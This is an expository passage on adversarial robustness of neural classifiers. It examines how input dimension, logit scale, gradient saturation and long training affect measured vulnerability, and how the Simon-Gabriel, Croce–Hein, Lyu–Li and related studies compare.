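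A typical derivative of a logit therefore has size $1/\sqrt{d}$. For the loss, the typical derivative is

$$|\partial_{x_i}\mathcal{L}| \;\approx\; \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\,\sqrt{(1-q_c)^2+\sum_{k\ne c}q_k^2}$$

where $q_k$ is the probability the network gives to class *k* and *c* is the correct class. If a network gives ten classes equal probabilities, the second factor is about 0.95. If it gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, the factor is only about 0.01.

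The reversed sign in the paper's formula for the loss gradient doesn't affect the theorem, which concerns only norms.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's assumptions about the weights hold at initialization but not after training. They present the theorem as an order-of-magnitude prediction to be checked on trained networks.

The results of one such check only partly matched the theory. An average-pooling layer replaces a block of values with their mean, and its fixed weights are smaller than randomly initialized ones, so it should shrink the gradients. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained 20 CIFAR-10 networks with average pooling and 20 with each of two alternatives. All had similar accuracy. The networks with average pooling were the least vulnerable, but more vulnerable than the theory predicted. Their gradients were about ten times larger after training than at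 initialization. Training can therefore change the gradients substantially, even if the theory correctly predicts which design has smaller ones.

### Trained networks and larger images

To test how vulnerability grows with image size, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues made a dataset of about 80,000 photographs in 12 classes by merging similar classes from ImageNet, a large public collection. They shrank the photographs to 32, 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side and trained ten networks at each size. Both the average gradient norm and the vulnerability on held-out images grew roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$. Vulnerability grew a little more slowly at the largest sizes, but this slowdown disappeared when they used smaller attacks.

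Shrinking a photograph also removes detail, so the networks with fewer inputs had less information. The 2019 version avoids this problem by enlarging CIFAR-10 images to the same four sizes, which adds pixels but no detail. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used the same number of parameters at every size and spread out the points that each convolution reads, so that it covered a similar part of the picture. For these comparisons, they averaged the vulnerability on test images over the last 20 epochs.

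Vulnerability again increased almost linearly with the gradient norm. The slope was the same for images up to 128 pixels per side and somewhat lower for 256.

Daniely and Shacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations*, later derived the same scaling, without analysing the loss, for random networks in which each layer is narrower than the one before. For most of these networks, a perturbation whose ℓ2 length is about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the image's length changes the output's sign for most inputs. Up to a constant factor, this relative length is about 1.8% for a 32-by-32 colour image and 0.23% for a 256-by-256 one.

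*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) extends the result to two-layer networks that are wider than their input, and proves that one gradient step is enough to find an adversarial example. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) covers networks of any fixed depth whose layers don't differ too much in width, and argues that they are vulnerable because they are nearly linear around each input. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) allows the last layer's weights to be fitted to training data, as long as the earlier layers stay random. None of these results covers a network in which training has changed every layer.

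In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues trained 192 networks on three image datasets, using four designs and four training or defence methods. They shrank high-resolution images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side and trained each network at one size. For each correctly classified image, they looked for the smallest perturbation that changed the prediction.

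They then recorded the mean squared change per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, that was enough to fool a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. These are the values for the most robust network at each size:

| Dataset | 64 pixels | 400 pixels | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds, 15 classes | 0.000667 | 0.0000432 | 15 times |
| Food, 30 classes | 0.000316 | 0.0000568 | 6 times |
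| AI-generated images, sorted by generator | 0.0000711 | 0.00000308 | 23 times |

An image with 400 pixels per side has about 39 times as many values as one with 64. If the change needed per value shrank like $1/\sqrt{d}$, its square would shrink by a factor of 39. Vulnerability grew more slowly than that in all three rows. The reduction varied much more for undefended networks, from a factor of about 7 to about 130 on the food and AI-generated images. The experiment supports the claim that larger images make attacks easier, but not a precise $\sqrt{d}$ law for all trained networks.

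It also leaves the cause open. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider a rival explanation, that the geometry of high-dimensional space makes adversarial examples unavoidable for any classifier. The proofs of this claim assume that each class of images is spread out over the space, but the researchers estimated that the volume of each class shrinks at least exponentially as the dimension grows, so the proofs don't apply to such images. They conclude that adversarial examples could still come from geometry together with the data, or from the networks themselves.

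One of their four designs is hard to reconcile with an explanation based only on initialization. It resizes every image to 224 by 224 pixels and passes it to CLIP, a network they didn't retrain, so CLIP had the same number of inputs and the same initial weights in every case. Attacks on the undefended version still became easier as the original images got larger, by a factor of about 7 on the food images and 26 on the AI-generated ones.

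### The training curves

All these comparisons are between networks, but gradient overfitting concerns a single network at different points in training. For the training curves, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 256 by 256 pixels. The network had eight 64-channel convolution layers, each followed by batch normalization and a ReLU, and then one fully connected layer. They used several strengths of PGD training, including none.

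During training they attacked the test images with PGD, limiting the change to 0.08% of the pixel range. Ordinary image files store each colour value as one of 256 levels, so this is about a fifth of one level, and rounding the attacked image to whole levels would undo the attack. The experiment therefore measures how sensitive the network is to tiny changes, not how robust it is to an attacker who can only submit ordinary image files.

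With little or no PGD training, the curves moved as follows after about 50 epochs:

| Quantity | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Error | falls | falls |
| Cross-entropy loss | falls | rises |
| Loss damage | falls | rises |
| Input gradient norm | falls | rises |
| Adversarial error | not plotted | rises |

The vulnerability on test images rose too. The network's test error showed no overfitting, but its test loss increased greatly. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues were struck by how closely the adversarial error, vulnerability, loss damage and gradient norm on test images followed the shape of the test loss.

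They write in the caption that the rising cross-entropy "still signals some form of overfitting (that could be called 'gradient-overfitting')". They add that this overfitting makes the network more vulnerable.

In the introduction to the same paper, they mistakenly call the rising loss "training loss", but the figures show that the test loss rose while the training loss fell. This could mislead anyone who reads only the introduction, since a rising training loss would suggest that training had failed.

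The rise in adversarial error is the most informative of these results because it means the network got more of the attacked images wrong than before, even though it got more of the original images right. A rise in accuracy damage could come merely from a fall in ordinary error.

In the training curves, ordinary classification error fell for many epochs without reducing vulnerability. This also limits a suggestion that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues make elsewhere in the paper, that reducing ordinary error should help against attacks because the loss gradient is smaller when the network gives less probability to the wrong classes.

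The evidence is narrow because it comes from a small network and from images whose extra pixels contain no new information. The curves are also smoothed by averaging over epochs, which makes slow trends easier to see but hides changes from one epoch to the next. Many properties of a network drift in one direction during long training, so two curves can have the same shape without either quantity affecting the other.

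### Stopping at the lowest test loss

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues compared the 20 epochs that had the lowest test loss to the last 20 epochs to see what the extra training had changed.

A given gradient norm went with about the same loss damage at both stages, but the damage was about twice what Lemma 2 predicts. The average gradient between an image and its attacked version was about twice as large as the gradient at the original image, so the gradient at the image tracks the damage well but underestimates it. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that this may be why training on PGD attacks, which take several steps, protects a network better than training on single-step attacks.

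Loss damage and accuracy damage were closely related both at the lowest test loss and at the end of training, but the same rise in cross-entropy corresponded to a different drop in accuracy at each stage. So one can't infer the growth in vulnerability directly from the growth in gradients, even though both increased. Accuracy damage and vulnerability, by contrast, remained almost exactly proportional. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues infer that the first relation changed because cross-entropy differs from the 0/1 loss, not because accuracy damage differs from vulnerability.

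They also compared the networks at the lowest test loss with those at the end of training, for each strength of PGD training. The earlier networks were considerably less vulnerable and slightly less accurate. The last epoch isn't necessarily the best choice for someone who cares about both robustness and accuracy, even if it has the lowest test error.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues chose the early epochs by their loss on the same test images they used to measure accuracy and vulnerability. In practice, one would have to choose the epoch on separate validation images. The comparison also doesn't show that the test loss caused the difference, because the many additional epochs of training also changed the networks in other ways.

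### Gradients on training and test images

The gap between training and test images appeared at all four image sizes, including the original 32 by 32 pixels. After about 50 epochs, the average ℓ1 norm of the gradient fell steadily on the training images, even without PGD training, and no longer depended on the number of inputs $d$. On the test images, the norm rose and was proportional to $\sqrt{d}$, as the theorem predicts for an untrained network.

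Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that without a strong gradient penalty, a network's gradients away from the training images tend to return to their large initial values. On this view, training flattens the loss around those images but has little lasting effect elsewhere.

The $\sqrt{d}$ growth on test images fits this idea, but part of the gap has a simpler explanation. The loss gradient also depends on how much probability the network assigns to the wrong classes. Late in training, the network assigns them almost no probability on nearly all the training images, but nearly all the probability on test images it confidently misclassifies. The loss gradients could therefore differ greatly between training and test images even if the logits were equally sensitive on both. Comparing the gradients of the logits would separate the two explanations.

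*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) describes one way properties of the initial network can survive training. Each gradient descent step adds a combination of training images to a first-layer neuron's weights. If all the training images lie in a subspace (a flat slice of the input space), the part of the weights perpendicular to it stays at its initial value unless something else, such as weight decay, shrinks it. The paper proves that the trained network has an adversarial perturbation for every example in the subspace.

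The enlarged CIFAR-10 images are of this kind if the enlargement copies or averages pixels, as is usual. Each has 196,608 values, but the 3,072 values of the original determine all of them. An attacker can change the image in many directions in which no training image varies. PGD training does include such changes, because the attacks aren't confined to the subspace.

However, the proof is for two-layer networks, so it applies to the eight-layer convolutional network only by analogy. It also can't explain the gap between training and test images by itself, because both lie in the same subspace and the leftover weights affect both.

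## Whether rising loss means rising vulnerability

In the 2019 training curves, test loss, input gradients and vulnerability on test images all rose together. But a rising test loss doesn't imply that a network is getting easier to fool, because the loss and the input gradient depend on how large the logits are, whereas vulnerability depends only on which logit is largest.

### Multiplying every logit by the same number

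Suppose someone multiplies all the logits of a trained network by a positive number *s*. As with the hypothetical Networks A and B, this changes the loss but no decision, on any input, attacked or not. Test error, vulnerability and adversarial error therefore stay exactly the same, while the input gradient becomes

$$\partial_x \mathcal{L}_s = s\sum_{k\neq c} q_k^{(s)}(x)\,\big(\partial_x f_k(x)-\partial_x f_c(x)\big)$$

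where $q_k^{(s)}$ is the probability of class *k* after the multiplication. On a correctly classified image, the wrong classes' probabilities shrink roughly like *e* to the power of minus *s* times the margin. They shrink faster than *s* grows, so the gradient eventually goes to zero. On a misclassified image, the wrong classes' probabilities approach a total of 1, and the gradient grows roughly in proportion to *s*.

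A linear classifier with two classes gives a small example of the effect on the averages. Its logit difference is $s\,(v\cdot x)$, the label *y* is 1 or −1, and the loss is $\log(1+e^{-s\,y(v\cdot x)})$. The classifier gets nine of ten test points right, each with a signed score $y(v\cdot x)$ of 1, and gets the other wrong, with a score of −0.5. An ℓ∞ attack of size ε can change the score by at most $\varepsilon\|v\|_1$, which is 0.6 here.

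| *s* | Mean loss | Mean ℓ1 gradient norm, in units of ‖v‖₁ | Mean loss damage | Error | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 10% | 10% |
| 20 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.20 | 10% | 10% |

An attack can lower the nine correct scores only from 1 to 0.4, which changes no decisions. It can raise the tenth score from −0.5 to 0.1, which corrects a mistake. The vulnerability is 10% because that decision can change. An attacker who wants errors wouldn't make this change, so the adversarial error is also 10% at every scale.

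As *s* grows, the mean loss falls and then rises, like a test loss curve. Between *s* = 3 and *s* = 20, the loss and the gradient norm both grow about fivefold, and the loss damage more than triples. Larger logits alone can reproduce these three curves from the 2019 experiment, but not the rises in vulnerability and adversarial error that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also measured. If their attack measured vulnerability equally well throughout training, something besides the logit scale must have changed in their network.

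The scale probably also grew, which could explain why the relation between loss damage and accuracy damage changed late in training. In the table, loss damage increases with *s* while accuracy damage stays at zero.

### Which images make up the averages

The averages in the example hide opposite trends. This table shows how much the nine correct points and the one mistake contribute to each mean:

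| *s* | Loss, correct points | Loss, mistake | Gradient, correct points | Gradient, mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.282 | 0.097 | 0.242 | 0.062 |
| 3 | 0.044 | 0.170 | 0.128 | 0.245 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.501 | 0.000 | 0.993 |
| 20 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 2.000 |

Correctly classified points account for about 80% of the mean gradient norm at *s* = 1 but almost none of it at *s* = 10, where a single misclassified point determines both averages.

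An attack can add errors only on images that the network classifies correctly, because misclassified images already count as errors. In a very confident network, however, the mean input gradient depends mostly on the misclassified images. The curves for mean gradient and adversarial error can therefore have the same shape even though they depend on different images.

Images close to a decision boundary are an exception. If the network classifies an image correctly but with a margin near zero, the wrong classes still have about half the probability, so the loss gradient can be large. Such an image is also easy to push across the boundary. If the number of these images grew during training, both the mean gradient and the adversarial error would rise. The published averages don't show whether that happened.

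The split also shows how the mean gradient can rise while the network makes fewer mistakes. The mistakes' contribution rises only if their gradients grow by a larger factor than the error falls. If the error halves, for example, the gradient on each remaining mistake must more than double.

### The margin divided by the gradient

A test of whether a network has become less robust needs a measure that doesn't change with the scale of the logits. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) provides such a measure, a lower bound on how far an attacker must move an input to change the network's decision.

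Let *c* now be the class that the network predicts, and *k* any other class. The decision can't change from *c* to *k* until the difference $f_c - f_k$ has fallen to zero. Along the path from the image to its attacked version, this difference changes at a rate that depends on its gradient. By Hölder's inequality, the total change is at most the length of the perturbation times the largest gradient norm on the path. Any perturbation δ that changes the decision and stays within a radius *R* must therefore satisfy

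$$\|\delta\|_p \;\ge\; \min_{k\neq c}\;\frac{f_c(x)-f_k(x)}{\displaystyle\max_{\|z-x\|_p\le R}\|\partial_x f_c(z)-\partial_x f_k(z)\|_q}$$

with *p* and *q* paired as in the 2019 lemma. Nobody has checked the gradients beyond *R*, so the guaranteed distance can't exceed *R* itself. The theorem uses whichever *R* gives the longest guarantee.

If the prediction is correct, the smallest numerator is the margin. Multiplying the logits by *s* multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by *s*, so the distance stays the same. For a linear classifier, the bound is exact. In the ten-point example, the correctly classified points are $1/\|v\|_1$ from the boundary at every scale, and the attack can move a point by at most $0.6/\|v\|_1$.

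Now suppose that during training the margin of a correctly classified image grows from 4 to 12, while the norm of the gradient of the logit difference grows from 40 to 240. With two classes and nearly linear logits, the image changes as follows:

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 4 | 12 |
| Gradient norm of the logit difference | 40 | 240 |
| Cross-entropy loss | 0.018 | 0.000006 |
| Gradient norm of the loss | 0.72 | 0.0015 |
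| Distance to the boundary | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Tripling the logits alone would have raised the margin to 12 and the gradient norm to 120, leaving the distance at 0.10. The gradient norm also doubled beyond that, which halved the distance. An attacker now needs a perturbation only half as large, even though the image's loss and loss gradient make it look much safer than before.

The same example shows that the first-order estimate of how much an attack raises the loss can be far too low for a confident network. With a limit of 0.075, the attack lowers the later network's margin from 12 to −6 and raises its loss to about 6. The estimate, which multiplies the limit by the loss gradient, gives a rise of about 0.0001.

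Simon-Gabriel and colleagues cite this theorem to support their suggestion that lowering ordinary error should help against attacks. They argue that overcoming a larger margin takes larger logit gradients. The argument holds only if the logit gradients don't grow faster than the margins. In the example they do, so the network becomes less robust even though its margins grow.

Cross-entropy falls as the margin between class scores grows, but it has no term that limits the gradients of those scores. Hein and Andriushchenko therefore add a separate penalty on the gradients, the cross-Lipschitz regularizer, which Simon-Gabriel and colleagues later tested.

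The bound is hard to compute for a deep network because the denominator is the largest gradient anywhere within the radius. Hein and Andriushchenko compute it for kernel methods, which classify an input by its similarity to training examples, and for networks with one hidden layer. The computation grows rapidly with more layers. A faster method is to divide the margin by the gradient norm at the image itself. This estimates the distance without guaranteeing it, and the estimate will be too large if the gradient is larger nearby.

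### Large margins in networks that are easy to fool

In real networks, large margins don't imply robustness. In *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021) trained 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, some normally and some adversarially. They measured the logit gap, the largest logit minus the second largest, which equals the margin when the prediction is correct.

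The gaps were much larger in the normally trained networks. In the adversarially trained ones, many gaps were close to zero and few exceeded five. Yet the normally trained networks were far less robust:

| Dataset | Training | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Normal | 94.5% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 74.0% | 41.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Normal | 76.1% | 0.0% |
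| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial | 49.1% | 19.3% |

Hein and Andriushchenko's argument implies that the normally trained networks also had large gradients. If a perturbation of size 0.03 overturns a logit difference of 10, the gradient of that difference must have a norm of at least 333 somewhere within the perturbation limit.

Within a single adversarially trained network, accuracy under attack was higher on images with larger gaps. The gap therefore indicates robustness when comparing images within such a network, but not when comparing networks whose gradients differ. The same caution applies to comparing two epochs of one training run, because the network at each epoch is different.

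Seguin and colleagues also tracked the largest logit on training images over 200 epochs. In normal training, it grew quickly on nearly all of them. In adversarial training, it stayed small on most images until very late, then became large too. The network still remained highly robust, so large logits alone evidently don't make a network fragile.

### When the attack loses its gradient

The scale of the logits doesn't affect a network's true vulnerability, but it can affect the attack that researchers use to measure it.

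PGD usually follows the gradient of the cross-entropy, which nearly vanishes on images that the network classifies correctly with very high confidence. In exact arithmetic, a tiny gradient wouldn't stop an ℓ∞ attack, because the attack uses only the sign of each derivative. But rounding can make the gradient exactly zero. In single precision with two classes, the correct class's probability rounds to 1 at a margin of about 17, and its contribution to the gradient becomes zero. At a margin of about 100, the other class's probability also rounds to zero, so the attack has no direction to follow, even if an adversarial example lies nearby.

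In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) demonstrate this on a CIFAR-10 network from Atzmon et al. (2019). They ran 100 steps of PGD with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031, first on the original logits and then on the logits divided by 10, 100 and 1,000. On the original logits, almost every derivative was exactly zero, and the attack achieved little. Dividing the logits was enough to make the attack work, although it does not change the network's decisions.

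The network classified 81.30% of the test images correctly without an attack. Its accuracy was still 79.67% under an improved form of PGD that follows the cross-entropy, so that attack alone would have made the network look almost immune. But a combination of different attacks reduced its accuracy to 40.22%, close to the 43.17% that Atzmon and co-authors had reported.

In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of logit scale in text classifiers. For one network, which classified film reviews as positive or negative, they multiplied the logits until average confidence reached 99.98%, then ran four standard attacks that replace words or alter characters.

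They also tested a simple countermeasure. The attacker applies temperature scaling, with the divisor that gives the lowest loss on validation examples, and searches for adversarial examples on this rescaled copy. The examples are then tried on the original network. These are the accuracies:

| Network and attack | No attack | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original logits | 88.96% | 31.39% | 17.82% | 20.42% | 20.11% |
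| Logits scaled up | 88.96% | 37.71% | 54.35% | 59.29% | 65.60% |
| Logits scaled up, attacker rescales | 88.96% | 31.39% | 17.82% | 20.45% | 21.64% |

The scaled-up network appeared up to three times as robust, but rescaling removed almost all of the apparent gain. Some of these attacks don't use gradients. They change the text and measure how the predicted probability responds, but when that probability stays close to 100%, the response is little help in finding promising changes.

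Overconfidence can also arise by accident. One adversarial training method normalized its gradients and produced networks that were almost always nearly 100% confident. Their accuracy under the DeepWordBug attack was 66.73%, but it fell to 22.89% when the attacker rescaled the logits. Raina and colleagues therefore recommend rescaling the logits in every robustness test.

In all these cases, saturation made a network look more robust than it was, so it can't explain why Simon-Gabriel and colleagues measured more vulnerability late in training. It may have hidden part of the rise.

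Larger logits could make PGD stronger in one way. With more than two classes, the cross-entropy gradient mixes the directions towards all the wrong classes, and larger logits give more weight to the wrong class with the highest logit. PGD might then find more adversarial examples even though the network's decisions are the same. This effect is probably small for perturbations as small as those in the training curves, but only testing with another attack could rule it out. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used DeepFool, which works with logit differences, to compare networks with different gradient penalties, but they used PGD for the training curves.

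### The "super-fitting" defence

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2022) later presented saturation as a defence in *CE-based white-box adversarial attacks will not work using super-fitting*. They trained two networks on CIFAR-10 for up to 30,000 epochs, using cross-entropy and no adversarial training. They then attacked the test images with 20 steps of PGD under an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, about 3% of the pixel range.

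A small convolutional network classified 88.97% of the images correctly without the attack and 83.72% with it. For an 18-layer ResNet, the figures were 83.85% and 68.75%. The accuracies under attack are very high for networks trained without adversarial examples. Meanwhile, the cross-entropy on the attacked images kept rising. Yang and colleagues call this late stage of training "super-fitting".

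They attribute it to the vanishing gradient. In the small network, the correct class's average logit was far above the others, which were mostly well below zero. To reach this state sooner, they added the largest wrong logit minus the correct one to the training loss. Minimizing this difference pushes the correct logit's margin up without limit. They compared the resulting network with about 50 published defences and reported that it had the highest accuracy under attack.

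Yang and colleagues claim that super-fitting can resist every attack based on cross-entropy, including future ones. Even if this is right, it doesn't make the network robust, because an attacker can use a different loss. They tested only attacks that used cross-entropy, including a version of A3 in which they replaced the usual margin-based loss with cross-entropy. They mention AutoAttack and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which use other losses, but don't report results for either.

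Their figures suggest that the attacks weren't working properly. In one test, a network's accuracy was 89.05% without an attack and the same under two different attacks. One would expect this if the gradients were zero and the attacks left the correctly classified images unchanged.

In another test, an 18-layer ResNet trained only on the new term had 82.65% accuracy without an attack and 84.21% under PGD. An effective attack can't raise accuracy, since it could always leave the image unchanged. But PGD starts from a random point, which the model may happen to classify correctly even if it misclassified the original image, and PGD can then stay at that point because it has no gradient to follow.

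In the 2019 training curves, the error under attack rose with the test loss. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, saw this error fall while the loss on attacked images rose. The networks, attack sizes and lengths of training differed, so the results don't contradict each other, but measured robustness fell in one case and rose in the other as cross-entropy increased.

### Attacks that don't depend on the scale

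A better attack needs a loss whose gradient survives when the network is confident. The Carlini–Wagner loss is simply the negative of the margin:

$$\text{CW} = -f_c(x) + \max_{k\neq c} f_k(x)$$

Here *c* is again the correct class. The loss is positive exactly when the network misclassifies the input, and its gradient doesn't contain the probabilities, so it doesn't vanish as they saturate. It does still grow with the logits, and Croce and Hein warn that an extreme rescaling could in principle disrupt it too. They propose dividing by another difference of logits, so that the scale cancels:

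$$\text{DLR} = -\,\frac{f_c(x)-\max_{k\neq c} f_k(x)}{f_{(1)}(x)-f_{(3)}(x)}$$

where $f_{(1)}$ and $f_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. They call this the difference of logits ratio. The two hypothetical networks that classify an image of a cat show the difference between the three losses:

| Loss | Network A, logits 2, 1, 0 | Network B, logits 10, 5, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.41 | 0.007 |
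| Carlini–Wagner | −1 | −5 |
| Difference of logits ratio | −0.5 | −0.5 |

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein built around this loss, runs four attacks and counts an image as fooled if any of them succeeds:

- A form of PGD that chooses its own step sizes and follows the cross-entropy.
- The same method with a version of the ratio loss that aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision.
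- Square Attack, which tries random changes and uses only the network's scores, not its gradients.

Croce and Hein tested 49 published networks with deterministic defences. All but one had lower accuracy under AutoAttack than their original papers had reported. The reduction exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight.

For most networks, the choice of loss mattered only moderately. Across 43 networks, average accuracy under the improved PGD attack was 54.0% with the cross-entropy loss and 48.5% with the ratio loss. The gap was much larger in the worst cases, including a 110-layer ResNet that kept 89.48% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack and 0.00% under the ratio-loss attack. Saturation needn't be the cause in every case, because defences can disrupt gradients in other ways.

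The ratio loss can also fail on a network whose output jumps from one value to another, because it needs useful gradients. Croce and Hein include Square Attack partly for this reason. On one such network, accuracy was 32.34% under attack with the ratio loss and 20.44% under Square Attack.

### Measurements that would tell the two apart

Researchers could study gradient overfitting by saving the network at several epochs and testing each version with measurements that distinguish changes in scale from changes in robustness. The table gives the results expected if only the scale changes, and those expected if the decision boundaries move closer to the correctly classified images.

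| Measurement | Only the logits grow | The boundaries move closer |
|---|---|---|
| Loss gradient, correct images | Eventually shrinks | Can shrink or grow |
| Loss gradient, misclassified images | Grows | Can shrink or grow |
| Margin divided by the gradient norm of the logit difference, correct images | Stays the same | Shrinks |
| Smallest perturbation that changes the decision, correct images | Stays the same | Shrinks |
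| Error under a scale-invariant attack | Stays the same | Rises if images come within the limit |
| Error under a cross-entropy attack | Can fall when the gradient vanishes | Can rise, or saturation can hide the rise |

The test loss is useful in this comparison only after temperature scaling at each epoch, which divides the logits by a single number chosen on validation images. If the late rise in loss then disappears, it came from the scale of the logits. If some of the rise remains, the probabilities have become worse in a way that rescaling can't correct, but this doesn't show that the decision boundaries have moved.

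The average distance to the boundary for correctly classified images also depends on which images are in that group. As test error falls, the network starts to classify some difficult images correctly, and many of them probably lie just inside the boundary. Adding them would lower the average even if no other image's distance changed. The cleanest comparison is therefore to measure how the distance changes for each image that the network classifies correctly at both the earlier and the later epoch.

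## Theories of long training: larger margins or less robust networks

Soudry and colleagues' theorem describes a linear classifier that keeps training long after it has fitted its data. Later papers study how such long training affects networks with several layers, and they seem to disagree about robustness. Some suggest that a network becomes harder to fool the longer it trains, while others prove that training leads to networks that are easy to fool, even when much more robust ones exist.

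### What long training does to a linear classifier

Since gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin boundary, long training should make a linear classifier more robust to ℓ2 attacks, at least at the training examples. This doesn't follow for ℓ∞ attacks. For those, the distance to the boundary is the margin divided by the ℓ1 norm of the weights, and gradient descent doesn't maximize this ratio.

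The theorem describes the limit of training, so it leaves open whether the error on new examples could get worse along the way. *Gradient Methods Never Overfit On Separable Data* (Shamir, 2020) rules out harmful overfitting of this kind for linear classifiers. If some boundary keeps a distance γ from all *m* training examples, then, up to logarithmic factors, the error on new examples after *T* steps is at most about $1/(\gamma^2 T)$ until *T* reaches *m*. After that, the bound stays at about $1/(\gamma^2 m)$, however long training continues. With γ = 0.1 and 10,000 examples, this final bound is 1%, ignoring constants and logarithms.

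This guarantee limits the error but not the cross-entropy, which can grow indefinitely on examples that stay misclassified. So even in the linear case, test loss can rise while the boundary moves away from the nearest training examples.

### A margin that grows in deep networks

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extend the linear theory to many deep networks. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights θ by a positive number *c* multiplies its output Φ by a fixed power of *c*:

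$$\Phi(c\theta; x) = c^L\,\Phi(\theta; x)$$

Fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks have this property if they have no bias terms (constants added to a neuron's input), and *L* is then the number of layers. Doubling every weight in a four-layer network multiplies its logits by 16 without changing any decision. To remove this effect of scale, Lyu and Li divide the smallest margin on the training set by the matching power of the weight norm:

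$$\bar\gamma(\theta) = \frac{\min_n q_n(\theta)}{\|\theta\|_2^L}$$

Here $q_n(\theta)$ is the margin of training example *n*. This normalized margin depends only on the direction of the weights.

Their main theorem assumes gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and a loss with an exponential tail, such as cross-entropy. It also assumes that the training loss at some point becomes low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly. From then on, a smoothed version of the normalized margin never decreases. If the loss is the sum of $e^{-q_n}$ over *N* training examples, the smoothed version is

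$$\tilde\gamma(\theta) = \frac{\log(1/\mathcal{L}(\theta))}{\|\theta\|_2^L}$$

It is never larger than the normalized margin, and the difference is at most $\log N/\|\theta\|_2^L$, which vanishes as the weights grow.

In their proof, Lyu and Li split the movement of the weights θ into changes in length and changes in direction, and show that the smoothed margin rises whenever the direction changes. They prove a similar result for gradient descent with finite steps, but only for smooth networks, which excludes ReLU networks.

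The theorem also describes where the weights are heading. Any direction they approach satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions of this problem:

$$\min_\theta \tfrac12\|\theta\|_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad q_n(\theta)\ge 1 \ \text{for every training example}$$

Any best solution must meet these conditions. For a linear classifier, meeting them guarantees the largest margin, but a deep network can meet them without reaching even a local maximum of the margin.

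The norm of the weights grows like $(\log t)^{1/L}$, and the logits grow with the *L*-th power of the norm. As in the linear case, the logits therefore grow like log *t* at any depth, and if the weights settle into a direction that misclassifies a held-out example, the loss on that example grows in proportion to log *t*.

### Ten thousand epochs on handwritten digits

Lyu and Li tested whether the growing margin makes a network more robust. They trained a four-layer convolutional network, with biases only in its first layer, on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. At a constant learning rate, the network fitted the training set after about 100 epochs, and its normalized margin then grew slowly. They sped this up by raising the learning rate as the training loss fell, and compared the network at five points:

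| Epochs | Training loss | Normalized margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | $10^{-10}$ | 0.000057 | 99.3% |
| 75 | $10^{-15}$ | 0.000095 | 99.3% |
| 107 | $10^{-20}$ | 0.00013 | 99.3% |
| 935 | $10^{-120}$ | 0.00046 | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | $10^{-882}$ | 0.00118 | 99.1% |

Here they normalized by the product of the layers' norms. They then used the ℓ2 Carlini–Wagner attack to estimate the smallest perturbation that would fool the network on each image. Pixel values ranged from 0 to 1.

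On training images, each longer-trained network was more accurate under attack than the one before it for perturbations smaller than about 0.3. For larger perturbations, the last network was clearly better than the first, but not always better than those in between. On test images, the five networks had almost the same accuracy under attack for perturbations below about 0.2. Above that size, accuracy improved over the first four networks, and the fifth was clearly better than the first. The pattern held when Lyu and Li changed the attack's settings. They also saw the normalized margin grow on CIFAR-10, but tested robustness only on MNIST.

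The test loss probably rose a great deal over the same period. The training losses in the table imply that the smallest margin on the training set grew from at most about 25 to about 2,000. If the misclassified test images had negative margins averaging a twentieth of that size, they would have added about 0.01 to the average test loss at epoch 38 and 0.9 at epoch 10,000. If so, this network became harder to fool while its test loss rose, the opposite of what Simon-Gabriel and colleagues saw in 2019. But its test error also rose slightly, from 0.7% to 0.9%, so this isn't a case of gradient overfitting.

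The comparison also starts very late in training. At epoch 38, the training loss was already about 300,000 times lower than the loss Soudry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network reached after 4,000 epochs. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about the stage at which test loss normally begins to rise.

### Margins in the weights and distances in the input

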